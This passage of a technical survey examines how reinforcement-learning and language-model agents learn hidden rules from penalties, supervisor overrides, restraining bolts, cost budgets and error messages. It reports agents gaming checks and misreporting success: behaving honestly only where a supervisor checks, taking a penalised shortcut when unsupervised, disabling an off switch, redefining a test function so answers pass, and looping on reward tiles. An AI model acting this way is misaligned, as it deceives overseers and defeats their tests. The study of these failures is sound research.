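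Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyze what several algorithms learn if the program records the action the environment actually carried out. They prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody intervened, as long as every action is still carried out often enough in every state. An agent that keeps attempting an action its supervisor overrides may therefore already be fully trained, in which case more training won't stop it.

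They also studied two versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the agent's next action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the next action the policy chooses, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the one the environment carries out. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, ignores individual steps and searches for policies with a high total reward.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The expected returns below include a 10% chance that the environment sends the agent to the option it didn't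 choose.

| Algorithm | Preferred option | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced these policies. An agent that completed the task honestly in both places and preferred reality would get a return of 1.8. The evolution strategy gets a higher return by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four despite their low returns, because the repeated failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

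Ignoring interventions isn't always desirable. In two other environments, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but also drank whisky that made their later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record. If the program recorded the moves the agent intended while drunk, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

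An override can prevent illegal actions whether the rule is visible, inferable or hidden, if the supervisor knows the rule and can act before the environment executes the action. The agent may still attempt illegal actions. If the program records the attempted move, the forum user's substitution can also teach the agent that the illegal move is as good as the legal one that replaces it. The agent will then depend on the substitution for as long as it runs.

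## Experiments that tell the agent it has broken a rule

Masks and overrides need someone who knows the rule and enforces it before every move. A designer can instead leave the choice to the agent and add an input that changes when the agent breaks a rule. Researchers have used the last reward, the state of a program that tracks the rule, a running account of violations, and a person's reaction as this input. Several of these systems greatly reduced violations, but the extra input can explain the improvement in only some of them.

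### The last reward and the last action

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent policy whose input at every step included its last action and the reward that followed. They drew a new task for each episode, so the policy could not succeed by memorising one answer. The training algorithm also used the reward, as usual. After training, they froze the weights and tested the policy on new tasks.

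The policy's weights are frozen, so it adapts through its memory, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the latest input. In the ten-step game with a hidden rule, a single number $h$ would be enough. It starts each episode at 0, changes to 1 if the last action was A and the last reward was negative, and otherwise stays the same. If the network's score is $5 - 10h$ for A and 0 for B, the policy plays A with 99.3% probability before a penalty and B with 99.3% probability after one.

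Training has to find weights that make the memory work this way. In episodes where A is illegal, playing B after a penalty raises the return, so the updates strengthen any connection between remembering a penalty and choosing B. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the design as combining slow learning in the weights with fast adaptation in the memory.

Wang and colleagues tested it on bandit problems. Each of two actions paid 1 point with its own probability, drawn between 0 and 1 at the start of an episode of 100 choices. They trained for 20,000 episodes and tested on 300 new ones. The policy lost less reward than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal in theory. (These figures are averages over the best 5 of 100 training settings.)

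They then removed only the reward from the input, so the policy still received the last action. Performance fell to chance on all the bandit tasks. In the task above, chance is about 50 points per episode, and the better action yields about 67 on average. This is the most direct evidence that a policy needs the reward as an input when nothing else distinguishes one episode from another. It doesn't show whether a policy needs the reward when the rule is visible or can be inferred, because a bandit problem has no other observations to learn from.

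Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used nearly the same design but added an input that flags the end of an episode. They kept the policy's memory across several episodes of the same task and erased it only when the task changed. The table shows average total rewards on their bandit problems.

| Actions | Choices | Random | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
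| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, the policy did worse than the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues instead trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, it matched them. The network could therefore represent a good way of adapting, but reinforcement learning had not found it. Similarly, on randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, RL² earned more than every hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2, against 150.2 for the best of them) but less than the best over 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

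Keeping the memory between episodes raises the expected return if a hidden rule lasts for more than one episode. Suppose the same action stays illegal for five episodes of the ten-step game. An agent that keeps its memory takes at most one illegal action in all five, so its expected return is 49.4, compared with 5 × 9.4 = 47 for an agent that starts each episode with an empty memory.

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in a maze by sight, with a penalty of 0.001 for hitting a wall. The agent received this penalty as an input but hardly needed it, because it could see when it had failed to move, and every step already carried a penalty of 0.04, which is 40 times as large.

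An agent can adapt without any reward input when landing a spacecraft. Gaudet and Linares (2019), in *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, trained a recurrent policy to land on a simulated Mars with an engine that sometimes failed at the start of the episode. After training, the weights stay frozen, but the policy's memory still responds to the sequence of observations and actions. This can be enough because a failed engine changes how the craft moves, whereas a hidden rule does not change what the agent observes.

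The policy learns to adapt in a way that suits its training tasks but may not suit others. If A were never illegal in training, the updates would not tend to create anything like $h$. If the rule changed mid-episode, the $h$ described above would stay at 1, and the agent would keep playing B despite receiving a penalty each time.

### The state of a rule-tracking automaton

Sometimes a rule depends on things the agent can't perceive. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where people are but not who they are or how old, and it doesn't remember whom it has served. The host wants it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors.

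Their solution is a *restraining bolt*, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt is a separate program with its own sensors, and it works in four steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".
2. A standard procedure turns the rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur.
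3. At each step, the bolt checks what has happened and moves the automaton to its next state.
4. The bolt sends the agent the automaton's state as an extra input, and sends the training algorithm an extra reward when the agent satisfies the rule.

The robot learns only how far it has got in satisfying the rule, for example that one guest has had a drink but no snack. It still doesn't learn anyone's age. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that without information about its progress, the agent couldn't act differently at different stages.

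They tested the bolt on the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. The agent observed the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, and the rule was to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could move the paddle and shoot learned to do this on a 4×6 wall in five minutes of training, while one that could only move the paddle took an hour on a 4×5 wall. In a follow-up, *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) used a bolt that forbade illegal actions in a game similar to Minecraft. These were picking something up or using a tool when there was nothing nearby to pick up or use.

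The 2019 paper proves that the agent can act optimally using only its own observation and the current automaton state, assuming that hidden features have no further influence on what happens next once these two inputs are known. This assumption fails when a hidden feature lasts for the whole episode. For example, a minor might sit at a different table each evening, and the robot's only rule might be never to serve a minor wine. After a mistake, the automaton's state shows that the robot has broken the rule, but not at which table. A robot without memory may therefore go back to that table, which it could avoid if it remembered where it was when the state changed.

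### Penalties that can be lost only once

The automaton for "never do X" has two states, "kept" and "broken". Doing X once moves it to "broken", and no action moves it back. This is logically correct, since nothing the agent does later can make it true that it never did X, but it fails as an incentive.

Suppose X earns 1 point per step, anything else earns 0, and the agent has six steps left after its first violation. The table shows what the agent can still earn under four ways of attaching 2 points to the rule.

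| Reward scheme | Keeps doing X | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points for every step while the rule is unbroken | 6 | 0 |
| One penalty of 2, at the first violation | 6 | 0 |
| A penalty of 2 at every step after the first violation | −6 | −12 |
| A penalty of 2 for each violation | −6 | 0 |

Under the first three schemes, an agent that keeps doing X ends up 6 points ahead of one that stops. The bolt's reward or penalty may well deter the first violation, but afterwards it no longer depends on what the agent does. The automaton input makes this worse. Without it, an agent has to treat "kept" and "broken" alike and might avoid X in both, whereas an agent with the input can learn that it can lose nothing more by doing X once the input changes to "broken", and more training makes it more certain of this.

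De Giacomo and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by ending an episode as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy the rule.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adopted the fourth scheme. Their bolt penalizes the agent when it breaks the rule and then resets the automaton to its starting state, so the next violation brings a new penalty. For a duty that lasts until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state instead, so the duty remains in force. They tested this on a simulated merchant who collects wood and ore and takes them to market. Entering a dangerous area carried a penalty of 5, and the map forced the merchant through one such area. The merchant avoided a second dangerous area, which they explain it would have entered without the reset because it "would be punished either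 way".

They also show that rewarding compliance can make an agent stall. In a smaller example, the merchant starts in a dangerous area, and the rule forbids cutting wood. The bolt pays $r$ for each step without a violation, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The merchant can obey the rule and deliver only ore, which takes 10 steps. It can break the rule and deliver wood as well, also in 10 steps. Or it can stay where it is and make 15 futile attempts to escape, collecting $r$ each time, and then lose 50 points. For the merchant to prefer obeying to cutting wood,

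$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.1$$

and for it to prefer obeying to stalling,

$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)} \approx 60.0$$

No value of $r$ satisfies both. A penalty for each violation removes the reason to stall, because a step without a violation earns nothing.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the same three researchers give each rule its own value function and prove that an optimal policy for these functions minimises the discounted number of violations. Such a policy exists as long as the agent never has to break one rule to keep another. Because of the discount, an agent that can't avoid a violation has a reason to postpone it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one.

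The automaton for "never do X" has only one state besides "broken", and the reset returns it there before the agent's next move. The automaton input is therefore the same before and after a violation, so the agent cannot tell from it that it has broken a hidden rule, even though training now penalises every repetition. If the hidden rule in the ten-step game came with such a bolt, the best policy would still play A ten times. To provide both the incentive and the information, the designer would have to penalise each violation and also give the agent a separate record of its violations.

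This affects how to interpret *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, in which Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) applied the repaired bolt to the game Pac-Man, using a deep Q-network and PPO. The agent ordinarily earns 200 points for eating a ghost. One rule forbade eating ghosts, and another required the agent to eat one before its score reached 100. The researchers trained separate agents on each rule and compared them with agents that had no bolt.

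| Rule | Algorithm | Violations per game without a bolt | Violations per game with a bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never eat a ghost | Deep Q-network | 3.71 | 0.009 |
| Never eat a ghost | PPO | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | Deep Q-network | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The first rule is a simple prohibition, so its automaton input never changes, and the near-disappearance of violations must come from the penalties in training. The agent could observe where the ghosts were, so this is a visible rule that ordinary reinforcement during training can teach. The automaton for the second rule does change state, but the agent also received the score, which gives largely the same information. The agents without a bolt received neither the penalties nor the automaton states, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

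A third rule required the agent to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. When the researchers combined it with the other two rules, which conflict with each other, the PPO agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game but failed to stand still afterwards only 0.003 times per game. An agent can therefore learn how to behave after a violation, as long as training continues past that point and the rules still have consequences.

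### A violation signal with its own value function

A designer who uses penalties must set their size relative to the reward for the task. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps penalties separate from that reward. The thesis describes a learning taxi supervised by a "judge", a program that represents the taxi company and the police. After each action, the judge decides whether a rule applied and whether the taxi broke it. If the taxi broke a rule, the judge sends a signal of −1.

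The taxi learns one value function from the reward and another from the violation signal. To choose an action, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting by the road, the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking spot nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
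|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it had a single value function with a penalty for each violation, any penalty below 40 would make it stop on the road.

In a test on a 10×10 grid, the taxi trained for two million steps and learned to avoid violations. It earned 77 points out of a possible 79 without a violation. In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The taxi broke no rule in this version, but it learned to wait for the evening before picking anyone up so that it would qualify for an exception, which let a late taxi with a passenger exceed the speed limit.

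The violation signal trains the second value function but is not an input to the policy. In the ten-step game, this taxi would learn to expect 0.3 violations per step from A and 0.7 from B, so it would play A at every step, as an agent with ordinary penalties would. If it could also wait, it would always wait, however large the reward for a legal action. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe the same weakness in a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first and therefore never leaves the garage. To address this, Alcaraz adds a tolerance margin that lets the taxi consider actions with slightly more expected violations than the minimum.

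The taxi does have one input that can reveal a hidden rule, a label that a human operator can set to "on", "off" or "none" for each rule. "None" leaves the decision to the judge. In one experiment, the program set the speed limit's label to "on" with a probability of 10% during training, even in situations that would normally exempt the taxi. The taxi learned to obey the limit whenever the label required it. This input works better than a violation signal because it arrives before the taxi breaks the rule, but it requires an operator who knows the rule.

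### Costs, budgets and penalty weights as inputs

Constrained reinforcement learning also separates violations from reward. Each action has a reward and a *cost*, and the agent should maximize its total reward while keeping its total cost within a budget $\delta$. If the agent receives the costs as an input, it can detect violations and respond immediately.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a policy that, like RL², adapts without changing its weights. The policy's input contains the states, actions, rewards and costs from all its episodes so far on the current task. The aim is for the cost to fall from one episode to the next, ideally below the budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues the same aim with a transformer that learns from stored histories.

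A designer can condense the costs into a single number. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the remaining budget after $t$ steps as

$$B_t = \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the cost at step $i$. As an input, this number would be enough to solve the ten-step game. The agent could play A while the budget is full and B once it has fallen, for the full 9.4 points. Unlike the last reward, which returns to normal after a legal move, the remaining budget stays down for the rest of the episode. With many possible actions, however, the agent would also have to remember which one lowered it.

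A budget on average cost does little to stop an agent from repeating an illegal action within an episode. This line of work requires the expected cost of an episode to stay below $\delta$. If each illegal action costs 1 and $\delta$ is 3.1, an agent that always plays A in the ten-step game satisfies the constraint because it averages three illegal actions per episode, even though it takes ten in some episodes.

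Another option is to make the weight of the penalty an input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2021) proposed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The policy trains with many different weights $\lambda$ and learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost for each of them. In deployment, a simple rule adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - d)\right)$$

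Here $c$ is the recent cost, $d$ is the cost the designer permits, and $\eta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ changes. After a violation, $\lambda$ rises and the policy becomes more cautious, although its weights haven't changed.

An agent that receives $\lambda$ as an input can become more cautious after a violation without learning which action is legal. In the version of the ten-step game with a waiting action, if $\lambda$ stays constant within each training episode, the agent learns to play A when $\lambda$ is below about 3.3 and to wait otherwise, as it would with a fixed penalty. Suppose that in deployment $\lambda$ starts at 2 and rises by 1 with each violation. If A is illegal, the agent plays it twice and waits for the other eight steps. It never tries B, because nothing in training connected a high $\lambda$ with B being legal. Its expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4, which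 is better than the 4 it gets without the input but well below 9.4.

### A person's reaction

All these inputs require a program that detects violations while the agent is running. Without one, a person who knows the rule may still be present. In the previous section's driving game, the passenger gave the agent no information until they stopped the car, but people usually react sooner, by frowning, stepping in or fixing the mistake themselves.

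In an *assistance game*, a human and an agent share the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The agent can learn to play such a game without ever receiving the reward as an input:

1. At the start of each training episode, a program draws a rule and shows it to the human player, or to a second policy that stands in for the human.
2. The agent acts on what it observes, which includes the other player's behaviour.
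3. The program computes the reward from the rule and sends it to the training algorithm.

The agent gets a higher return when it responds appropriately to the other player, so it learns during training to use the other player's reactions as evidence. No one has to compute a reward in deployment.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained agents in this way in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020), with a second policy playing the human. The pairs learned to share and seek information in ways the researchers had not programmed, including by asking and answering questions. The trained agent could also work with real people, who did significantly better with its help than alone.

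*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) analyses the same kind of game mathematically. If the human's policy is fixed, the paper treats the human as part of the environment and the reward function as a hidden part of the state. The game then becomes a POMDP in which the human's actions are observations about the reward. In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for a busy human without knowing which filling the human wants. The robot should make the dough, which every pie needs, and find out about the filling when the human is free.

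In the ten-step game, suppose a person frowns after 80% of illegal actions and never after a legal one. The agent should play A until it sees a frown and then switch to B. If A is illegal, the first frown comes after 1.25 attempts on average, so the return is 10 − 2 × 1.25 = 7.5. The overall expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 9.25, slightly less than the 9.4 for an agent that receives every penalty. If the person also frowned after 20% of legal actions, a frown after the first A would still raise the probability that A is illegal from 30% to 63%, which is enough to justify switching.

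The agent depends on people reacting as they did in training. An agent trained with the first of these two people treats the absence of a frown as evidence that A is legal. With someone who keeps a straight face, it would play A ten times and become more confident at each step that A is legal.

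## Experiments and field reports on language-model agents

A person's frown is useful to an agent because the agent can see it during the episode. Language-model agents often work with nobody watching, but the software they use responds to most of their actions, often in plain English.

### What a language model has to go on

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Apart from what training has left in its weights, all it can draw on is the text in its *context*. During a task with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, the context contains:

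- the instructions from the developer and the user, including a description of each tool;
- the model's own text so far, both reasoning and commands;
- the output of each tool, such as a web page, the contents of a file or an error message.

The model therefore chooses action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$, where

$$c_t = (\text{instructions},\ a_1, o_1,\ a_2, o_2,\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

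This list does not include rewards. In training, a grader, such as a set of software tests or a second model, usually scores the whole attempt after it ends, and the training algorithm uses that score to update the model. In deployment, there is often no grader.

The list does include the model's own past actions, which the designer of a recurrent policy has to feed back deliberately. A language model can therefore work out inferable rules, as long as the relevant text stays in the context.

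Suppose a model has to change a price in a shop's files, and the shop requires everyone to request access before writing to them. A transcript might look like this:

| Step | The model's command | The tool's output | Penalty, which the model never receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `write prices.csv` | `Refused: request access first` | −1 |
| 2 | `request_access prices.csv` | `Granted` | 0 |
| 3 | `write prices.csv` | `Saved` | 0 |

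The penalty at step 1 can't influence step 2 because it isn't in the context. The error message can, and it is more useful than the number would have been because it includes the fix. With only a −1, the model would have to work out whether the problem was the file, the price or the time of day. If the tool had returned `Saved` at step 1 without changing anything, the training algorithm could still have recorded the −1, but the model would have had no reason to take step 2.

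An error message helps only if the program that runs the agent passes it on. Suppose a language model plays chess, and the referee program allows three retries after an illegal move but sends the same prompt each time. The model is then in the same position as the memoryless policy at the wall. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being illegal, all four fail 0.8% of the time, and the model has a 28% chance of forfeiting the game within 40 moves. In a position where it has lost track of a piece and picks an illegal move with 95% probability, it forfeits 81% of the time. Adding the rejected move to the prompt would let the model use that information to choose differently. Adding the permitted moves, as in the *VAM* experiments, would show it what is legal before its first attempt.

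### Penalising the path

An agent that phones companies for a customer might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours, or by calling again after someone has asked it to stop. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the agent still gets credit for a success. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the rules against such calls *outcome-neutral* because breaking them doesn't decide whether the task succeeds. They test a way to teach agents these rules.

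Their starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. It has no critic. Instead, the model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at fixing a bug all fail, they all have a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the update changes nothing. Now subtract 1 from the two attempts that ran a destructive command. The average becomes −0.5, the destructive attempts have an advantage of −0.5 and the others +0.5, and the model learns something from four failures. The same is true of four successes. In general, if the total reward is the outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a score $\Phi$ for the path, its variance within a group is

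$$\mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt has the same outcome, only the middle term is left. On a chain of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi found that 65% of updates provided no learning signal when they rewarded only the outcome, compared with 8% when they also scored the path.

In one method, a program checks each action against a list of rules. Violating a rule subtracts a penalty from the reward for that action's tokens, and fulfilling a duty adds a credit. The penalties and credits are used in the training update but don't appear in the model's context. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, the rules were to check a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. These rules were visible or could be inferred, because the context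 included the refusals and the model's earlier checks. Models trained with only an outcome reward learned to do the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had no violations in nearly all episodes, and their success rates stayed high.

Li and Shi then tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weights model, on TerminalBench, where it runs real shell commands. The penalties applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The figures are averages over five runs.

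| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalties cut violations nearly sixfold, and the model did more useful work, so it had not simply become passive. The difference in success rate was within the variation between runs, but both models failed about nine times in ten, so this is a weak test of whether the penalties hurt performance. A more capable model might sometimes succeed by taking a destructive shortcut, in which case the penalties could lower its success rate more. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet tested a highly capable model.

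With a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, since doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid penalties. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. It is the same behaviour as waiting throughout the ten-step game, and it resembles the idle workers in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game. The trap is especially dangerous early in training, when every attempt fails and attempts differ only in their penalties. The size of the effect varied a lot between runs with larger models, so Li and Shi report the pattern without a precise figure.

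They derive four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the model should take instead.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes tries the right action during training, and that the check is hard to fool. Li and Shi use a few scripted demonstrations for the first purpose, and warn against a learned judge of compliance because the model can learn to exploit it.

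Without the credits and demonstrations, training no longer reliably produced agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. Designers may not need to write separate rules for every tool. Agents learned the file-handling tasks almost as efficiently with three general rules as with the hand-written ones. The general rules used only the environment's error codes and a label for whether each tool reads, changes or checks something.

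Demonstrations were most clearly needed in a task much like the shop example, where a file was falsely reported as `Saved`. The model had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the tool reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero, because training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. A single demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%.

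The failure with the rule in the prompt shows that information can be in the context without affecting what a model does, so an error message isn't guaranteed to work either.

### Running the same failed command again

Li and Shi also penalised repeated failures directly. On a set of software bugs, the model lost reward for rerunning a failed command or editing code without testing it, and gained reward for running tests and making edits. The 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially none of the bugs, so it learned nothing from an outcome reward alone and took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the added penalties and rewards, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, and repeated errors and untested edits fell towards zero.

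Li and Shi acknowledge that productive actions increased partly because the credits reward some of them. There were only two runs, and the model still fixed no bugs. But repeated errors fell, as the theory predicts for a rule the policy can infer. The failed command and its error message are both in the context, so a penalty during training can teach the policy to respond to them. The policy in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game got little practice at this.

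There is less evidence on penalties for malformed actions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on grid games with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for invalid actions. They chose models already trained to follow instructions, because small models without that training often produced invalid actions, which disrupted learning. The chosen models reliably produced valid actions, so the penalty rarely applied.

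### Penalising a bad answer or leaving it out

A designer who can detect violations in training can leave the offending samples out of the update instead of penalising them.

Researchers compared the two using Qwen 3 4B and a set of programming problems with a loophole. The grader called `run_tests()`, a function the model could redefine in its answer so that any solution would pass. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written itself. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but also redefined the function.

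Suppose one of four answers is correct, one cheats and two fail. Without a countermeasure, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the cheating answer has an advantage of +0.5. A penalty that changes its reward to −1 also changes its advantage to −1, so the update makes cheating less likely. Leaving out the cheating answer instead avoids reinforcing cheating but doesn't discourage it.

With a perfect detector, penalizing cheating answers kept cheating at about 0%, and leaving those answers out of the training data kept it at 0.9%. The two methods differed more in how often the model redefined the tests. Leaving out cheating answers led the model to do this more and more often, because correct answers that also redefined the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Penalties largely prevented this increase.

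Because real detectors make mistakes, each method has a drawback. When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, the penalty method punishes the whole answer, including its good code, while leaving the answer out only wastes it. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with penalties solved slightly fewer problems. But leaving answers out carried a greater risk of cheating, which rose above 20% in four of those runs and in only one run with penalties.

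Detector accuracy was a poor predictor of which runs would fail. Penalties based on a detector that read the model's internal activations eliminated cheating, although the detector was right only 80% of the time. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy let through an average of 15%. Each setting had three runs, and a single bad run produced that 15%, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Each answer here is an entire episode, so showing the model its penalty couldn't have helped it correct itself. The experiment is about how to use a penalty in the update, and it assumes someone has noticed the violation.

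### Gridworlds with a hidden objective

Çağatan and Zhao ran experiments in a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Some of these environments have both an *observed reward*, which is used in training, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wants.

The name "observed reward" is misleading for a language model, because only the training algorithm observes that reward. The prompts give the model a grid of characters, the four possible moves, and its last few observations and actions, but neither score.

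In the Absent Supervisor environment, the shortest route to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30 points. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see from the grid whether one is there. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses the same environment and reports returns of 41 for the detour, 17 for the shortcut with the penalty, and 47 for the shortcut without it.

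| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take it only when the supervisor is absent | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |

The second policy earns the highest training reward, so more training should, if anything, teach the agent to tell the two situations apart and misbehave in one of them.

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored about −50 or worse on both observed and hidden reward. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, in runs that stopped before training had fully converged.

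Çağatan and Zhao correctly conclude that reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two scores. The gap grew to about 15 points, which is what a 30-point penalty would produce if it went uncounted half the time. But the largest model's hidden reward also rose by almost 90 points, so training on the incomplete reward was much better for safety than no training. Their claim that the models settle on the shortcut before they find a safer policy is doubtful for the largest model. An agent that always took the shortcut could get a hidden reward of at most 17, but the largest model averages 25, so it must take the detour in some episodes. Its scores are closest to those of the second policy in the table, as one would expect if it had learned to behave better under supervision.

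Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard remedies on the smaller models, but none closed the gap. They lengthened the history in the prompt from 2 steps to 10, told the model to explore, assigned credit to individual steps and added a bonus for randomness. The instruction to explore only delayed the result, and a larger randomness bonus made the model write nonsense. None of these changes puts the missing penalty into the context or the update, so the model could not have learned from them that the tile is also forbidden when the supervisor is away.

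In another environment, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a small circuit. Arrow tiles give observed reward when the agent enters them in the right direction. The trained models learned to step on and off one arrow repeatedly, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into a similar two-square loop without any training on the game. In one episode it began moving back and forth after step 36, noted this in its reasoning a few steps later, and continued. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit too, but the model had received neither a goal nor a reward, so it can't have been responding to the reward within the episode. Its average hidden reward (12.7) was also higher than its observed reward (9.4). A simpler reading is that the model had no clear basis for choosing its moves and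 repeated itself, although the prompt included its last four steps.

Telling one version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at greater length reached 48 without the instruction, apparently by inferring the track's purpose from the grid.

Training also reproduced the behavior of the suicidal taxi from the discussion of ending episodes. On an island, most of the trained models learned to end the episode early by walking into the water. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead.

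### Putting rewards and warnings into the context

Gallego tested whether a model can learn from rewards that it does get to read. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and their weights stayed frozen throughout. Each round had two stages:

1. The model planned and played three episodes, writing out all its moves for each one in advance.
2. It then read a record of the three episodes with their rewards and wrote a set of rules for itself, which went into its prompt for the next round.

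In one version, a program with access to the hidden reward also marked each dangerous step in the record with a one-bit warning. There were three rounds. Because the model plans a whole episode at once, it can't react to a penalty until the next episode. The written rules serve the same purpose as the memory RL² carries between episodes, except that people can read the rules.

The table shows Claude's hidden reward in the last round, as the median of three runs.

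| Environment | No feedback | Reward only | Reward and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky and gold | −4 | 44 | 44 |
| Off switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Side effects | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |

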